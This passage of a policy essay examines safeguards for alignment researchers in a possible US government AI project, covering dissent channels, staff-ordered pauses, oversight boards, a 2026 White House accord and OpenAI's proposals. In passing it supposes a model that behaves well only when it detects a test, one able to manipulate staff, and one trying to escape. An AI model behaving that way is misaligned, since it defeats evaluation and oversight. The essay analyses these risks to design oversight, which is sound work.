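For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, only the National Security Agency had authority to send the messages, and she thinks the agency could do the same for the AI project. One office would then again control all the emergency warnings. The agency also uses frontier models, so it might be reluctant to pass on a warning about one it relied on.

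### A dissent channel that must give an answer

Several federal agencies have channels through which employees can object to a policy. Some only ensure that leaders hear the objection but place little duty on them to act. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that must resolve the dispute, modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for "differing professional opinions". In that process, a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the case. In an AI project, the internal auditors could sit on the panel. A surrogate could argue the case for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous, and the employee could appeal.

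Suppose an interpretability researcher finds that a new model behaves well only when its internal activity suggests that it has recognized a test, and her manager calls the evidence inconclusive. A reporting channel would let her send a memo, which the leaders could file without acting on it. A resolution channel would require three people who do not work for her manager to examine her measurements and reach a decision. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar had no right to such a review when they objected in 1971, and the Atomic Energy Commission adopted its interim rules four weeks later.

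The surrogate would give less protection in a small team. If only one person knows how to make a particular measurement, a complaint based on it identifies her. The panel would also need a way to make managers follow its decision, which Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify.

She adds that the channel would need legal protection against retaliation. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, has said it is "untested" whether the law covers dissent channels. Since 2013, federal contractors have been protected when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An alignment researcher might struggle to meet that standard, because experts disagree widely about how likely an AI disaster is and when it might happen. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe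 less likely.

Protection would also depend on which agency ran the project. The main whistleblower laws for federal employees and contractors exclude the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies, whose staff have narrower routes for complaints. The government can also end a career by withdrawing a security clearance. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of such a decision. Congress has since banned agencies from revoking clearances in retaliation for protected disclosures, but an employee who suspects retaliation must first complain within the agency. Oppenheimer's case suggests that a retaliatory motive is hard to prove when the official reasons are also plausible.

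### Pauses that staff can start

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent and extreme risk could order an immediate halt to a training run. A senior colleague, chosen by rota, would carry out the order and would avoid all contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate people. The employee who ordered the halt would justify it to the audit and risk teams within about an hour. If they found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. A longer pause would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say.

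Other industries have similar rules. Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop it by pulling a cord, construction companies give workers "stop work authority", and airlines train junior crew to challenge their captains. These precedents support the idea that junior staff often notice danger first. But a factory supervisor can usually confirm a fault by looking at the part, while alignment researchers may argue for weeks about whether a model is deceiving them.

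Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a spy or saboteur could abuse the power to halt. Staff could instead submit pause requests that the audit or risk team had to review quickly. This would guard better against sabotage, but might be too slow if a model became dangerous within hours. She prefers to give everyone immediate authority to halt, and to limit the damage by requiring senior approval after about an hour.

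The design's scheduled checkpoints would probably restrain the project more than emergency halts would. The technical teams would have to present a safety case before a model's first stage of training, after that stage, before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model received new permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The board could approve the next step only by a supermajority.

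Requiring a two-thirds vote to continue a project shifts the burden of persuasion to those who want to proceed. If the oversight committee in *AI 2027* had followed this rule, four opponents out of ten could have stopped the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause, and that leaders should prepare for that. A president who had created the project to beat China would then have a strong reason to change his own rules, because they had caused a long delay.

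### Who could dismiss the board

Congress would create the board by law, and its members would be civilians with technical expertise. They would decide whether the project could train a model at a new level of computing power and which research tasks it could give the model, but not how to use AI against other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, which physicists could only advise.

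She also looks at two nuclear bodies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The board oversees the government's own weapons plants, which makes it the closer match for a state-run project. Congress requires its members to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three of the five may come from one party. But the Energy Department only has to respond to the board's recommendations, not follow them. The commission can make binding rules, though mostly for private companies. An AI board would oversee the government's own work, as the safety board does, and make binding rules, as the commission does, a combination neither body has.

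A president could weaken such a board without repealing the law. In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. He had already dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs on whom Hastings-Woodhouse models her auditors. A judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The law on inspectors general also lets the defense secretary stop an investigation in his department on national security grounds, as long as he tells Congress. A project inside the Pentagon would therefore have weaker auditors than one inside the Energy Department.

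Choosing members could also cause trouble. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from the Commerce Department's testing centre and from non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research. But few people understand frontier models without having worked for a lab, and the White House removed Collin Burns from the testing centre within days because he had worked for Anthropic.

### The White House accord

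The United States has no state-run project and no law that would create these safeguards. The nearest equivalent to them is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

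The accord creates no legal duties. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord includes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and does not name the auditors. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have not agreed on a single testing method. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open the possibility of making them law later.

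On 3 December the government and the companies added dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce a process for controls that monitor the alignment of its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have held a first meeting of the board committee. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

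The accord could still help alignment teams, because the board committee is to receive reports from the people who run the controls as well as from the auditors. A safety researcher with a worrying result might then reach the directors without going through the chief executive. The Superalignment team apparently could not count on that in 2024. The result would also be harder to dismiss if an auditor agreed with the researcher. But the signatories did not promise a dissent channel, a right to pause or protection for staff who object. They could also fill the new internal teams with alignment researchers, who would then spend their time checking compliance, as much of the safety staff at Chinese labs does.

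Any company could abandon the accord without breaking a law. In 2023 the Biden administration collected similar voluntary promises. After Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 of the signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The companies may have kept testing their models anyway, since they had their own reasons to.

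### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Pete Hegseth, who blacklisted Anthropic, is also a member, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

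Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. If the 120 days run from that date, they end on 12 February 2027. The force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", the last of which is the closest to alignment. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

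Its most concrete plan so far is a system for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton is considering making such reports compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. A legal duty to report would help alignment staff, because a manager who asked them to keep quiet about an incident would be asking them to break the law.

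But Michael, the official designing the system, negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic. A lab in a contract dispute with the Pentagon might have to describe its models' failures to the official on the other side. The appeals court majority had already counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic. A lab's lawyers could reasonably advise its researchers to write down as little as possible.

Kupor has suggested an arrangement closer to Hastings-Woodhouse's. In an interview summarized in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to check their findings and enforce the rules. He also opposed a broad slowdown, arguing that other countries would not stop.

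The force may not last. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which relays Politico's account of the charter, reports that Wiles can extend the force after the 120 days or move its functions to another agency. Congress did not authorize the force, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, cited this as a reason to doubt that it could provide a durable strategy.

### Standards that staff may not see

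The government has also kept some of its rules for frontier models secret. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to need special review before release. The labs take part voluntarily. The test for that decision is classified, as Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The order does not require unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

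Classification has a sound purpose, because hostile states would learn from a published test which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok warns that developers without clearances may not learn how their own model was judged. An alignment researcher on a visa could spend months studying a model without knowing that officials had found a dangerous ability in it.

In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the government had decided not to publish its framework for reviewing models. The next month, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release it, arguing that members of Congress needed to see it while writing their own rules. A summary without the technical thresholds would meet much of that request without helping an attacker.

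### OpenAI's contract and its blueprint

OpenAI tried to protect its safety work by contract, and it published some of the terms when it announced its agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. It said it would keep control of its "safety stack" (the classifiers and other protections around its models) and run the models on cloud servers instead of installing them on military equipment. It also said that OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with clearances would stay involved.

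On paper, these terms do more for an alignment team than Anthropic's arrangement did. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov once it was installed, whereas OpenAI's cleared researchers might notice a failure and correct it. The terms do not help researchers who cannot get a clearance. They also leave open what would happen if a cleared researcher objected and the Pentagon disagreed.

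Either party could remove these protections when renegotiating the contract, and the Pentagon could buy from another lab if OpenAI refused. OpenAI's managers could also give them up in return for more business. If the government took over OpenAI, it would be both supplier and customer, so a contract could no longer restrain it.

On 2 June, OpenAI proposed rules for the whole industry in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper asks Congress to make the Commerce Department's testing centre permanent and, once the centre has enough expertise, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year. Companies would face enforceable penalties for breaking the rules on transparency, reporting and safety, and could not retaliate against employees who reported severe risks. Unlike the accord, these rules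 would have the force of law.

Under the blueprint, the centre could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If the centre ran out of time, staff or computing power before finishing its work, the developer could release the model without penalty. This rule protects companies from indefinite delays, but it also means that a lab would benefit from keeping the centre as short of money as it is now.

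The required evaluation would also come before a public release, and a state project might never release its best model. The blueprint partly covers this case with periodic outside assessments, which would include models used only internally. The testing centre would have to certify the assessors, so in a national project the government would be choosing who could examine its own work.

OpenAI proposes a rule protecting employees who take concerns to company leaders, regulators or other appropriate authorities. That list does not clearly include outside researchers, so the rule might not have protected the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October over alleged disclosures to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. California's SB 53 protects safety staff at large labs who report catastrophic dangers. Under that change, they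 would lose this protection unless Congress enacted an equally strong one. In a federal project they would probably lose it anyway, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies.

### One government in three roles

In 2026 the government was a customer of the labs and, to a limited extent, their regulator. A national project would make it the developer as well. The Atomic Energy Commission combined similar roles until Congress split it up in 1974. The table gives a judgment of how each safeguard would fare under that arrangement.

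| Safeguard | Who could remove it | If the state were developer, customer and regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Separate research teams | Project leaders, by cutting budgets | The teams could survive without enough chips to do much |
| Compulsory reports on models | Whoever sets the thresholds | Likely to survive, because officials want the information |
| Dissent channel with a panel | The agency, unless Congress writes it into law | Could survive, but the panel and the managers would have the same employer |
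| Pauses started by staff | Project leaders or the president | Short halts might survive, but long ones probably would not |
| Board with binding authority | Congress, or a president who dismisses its members | Only if its members were secure in their jobs |
| The accord's auditor and board committee | Any company that signed | The committee would disappear if a merger abolished the company's board |
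| OpenAI's contract terms | The Pentagon or OpenAI | No, because nobody outside the government could enforce them |
| Evaluation by the testing centre | The Commerce Department or the White House | Could continue, but the government would be testing its own model |

Officials have the least reason to remove safeguards that give them information. A president would want to know if a model had tried to escape, and would probably keep the reporting rules even after weakening the board. Safeguards that let staff delay a model are the most vulnerable to removal, because officials would want to remove them just when staff used them.

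The design would be sturdier if some reports went outside the executive branch. Hastings-Woodhouse would send warnings to the board, the auditors and officials, all of whom a president might be able to replace. Congress could require the project to send every safety case, and every dissent the panel rejected, to a committee with cleared members and staff. It could also let researchers testify to that committee in secret without their managers' permission. The committee could still ignore the researchers, as Congress largely ignored the reactor engineers for several years, but a president could not dismiss its members.

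Congress would need to pass such a law before a takeover, or as a condition of funding one. In an emergency, officials could create a project using existing contract and defence production powers and ask for legislation later. By then the researchers would already depend on the project for access to their models, and the president could veto any bill that gave them more power to delay the project.
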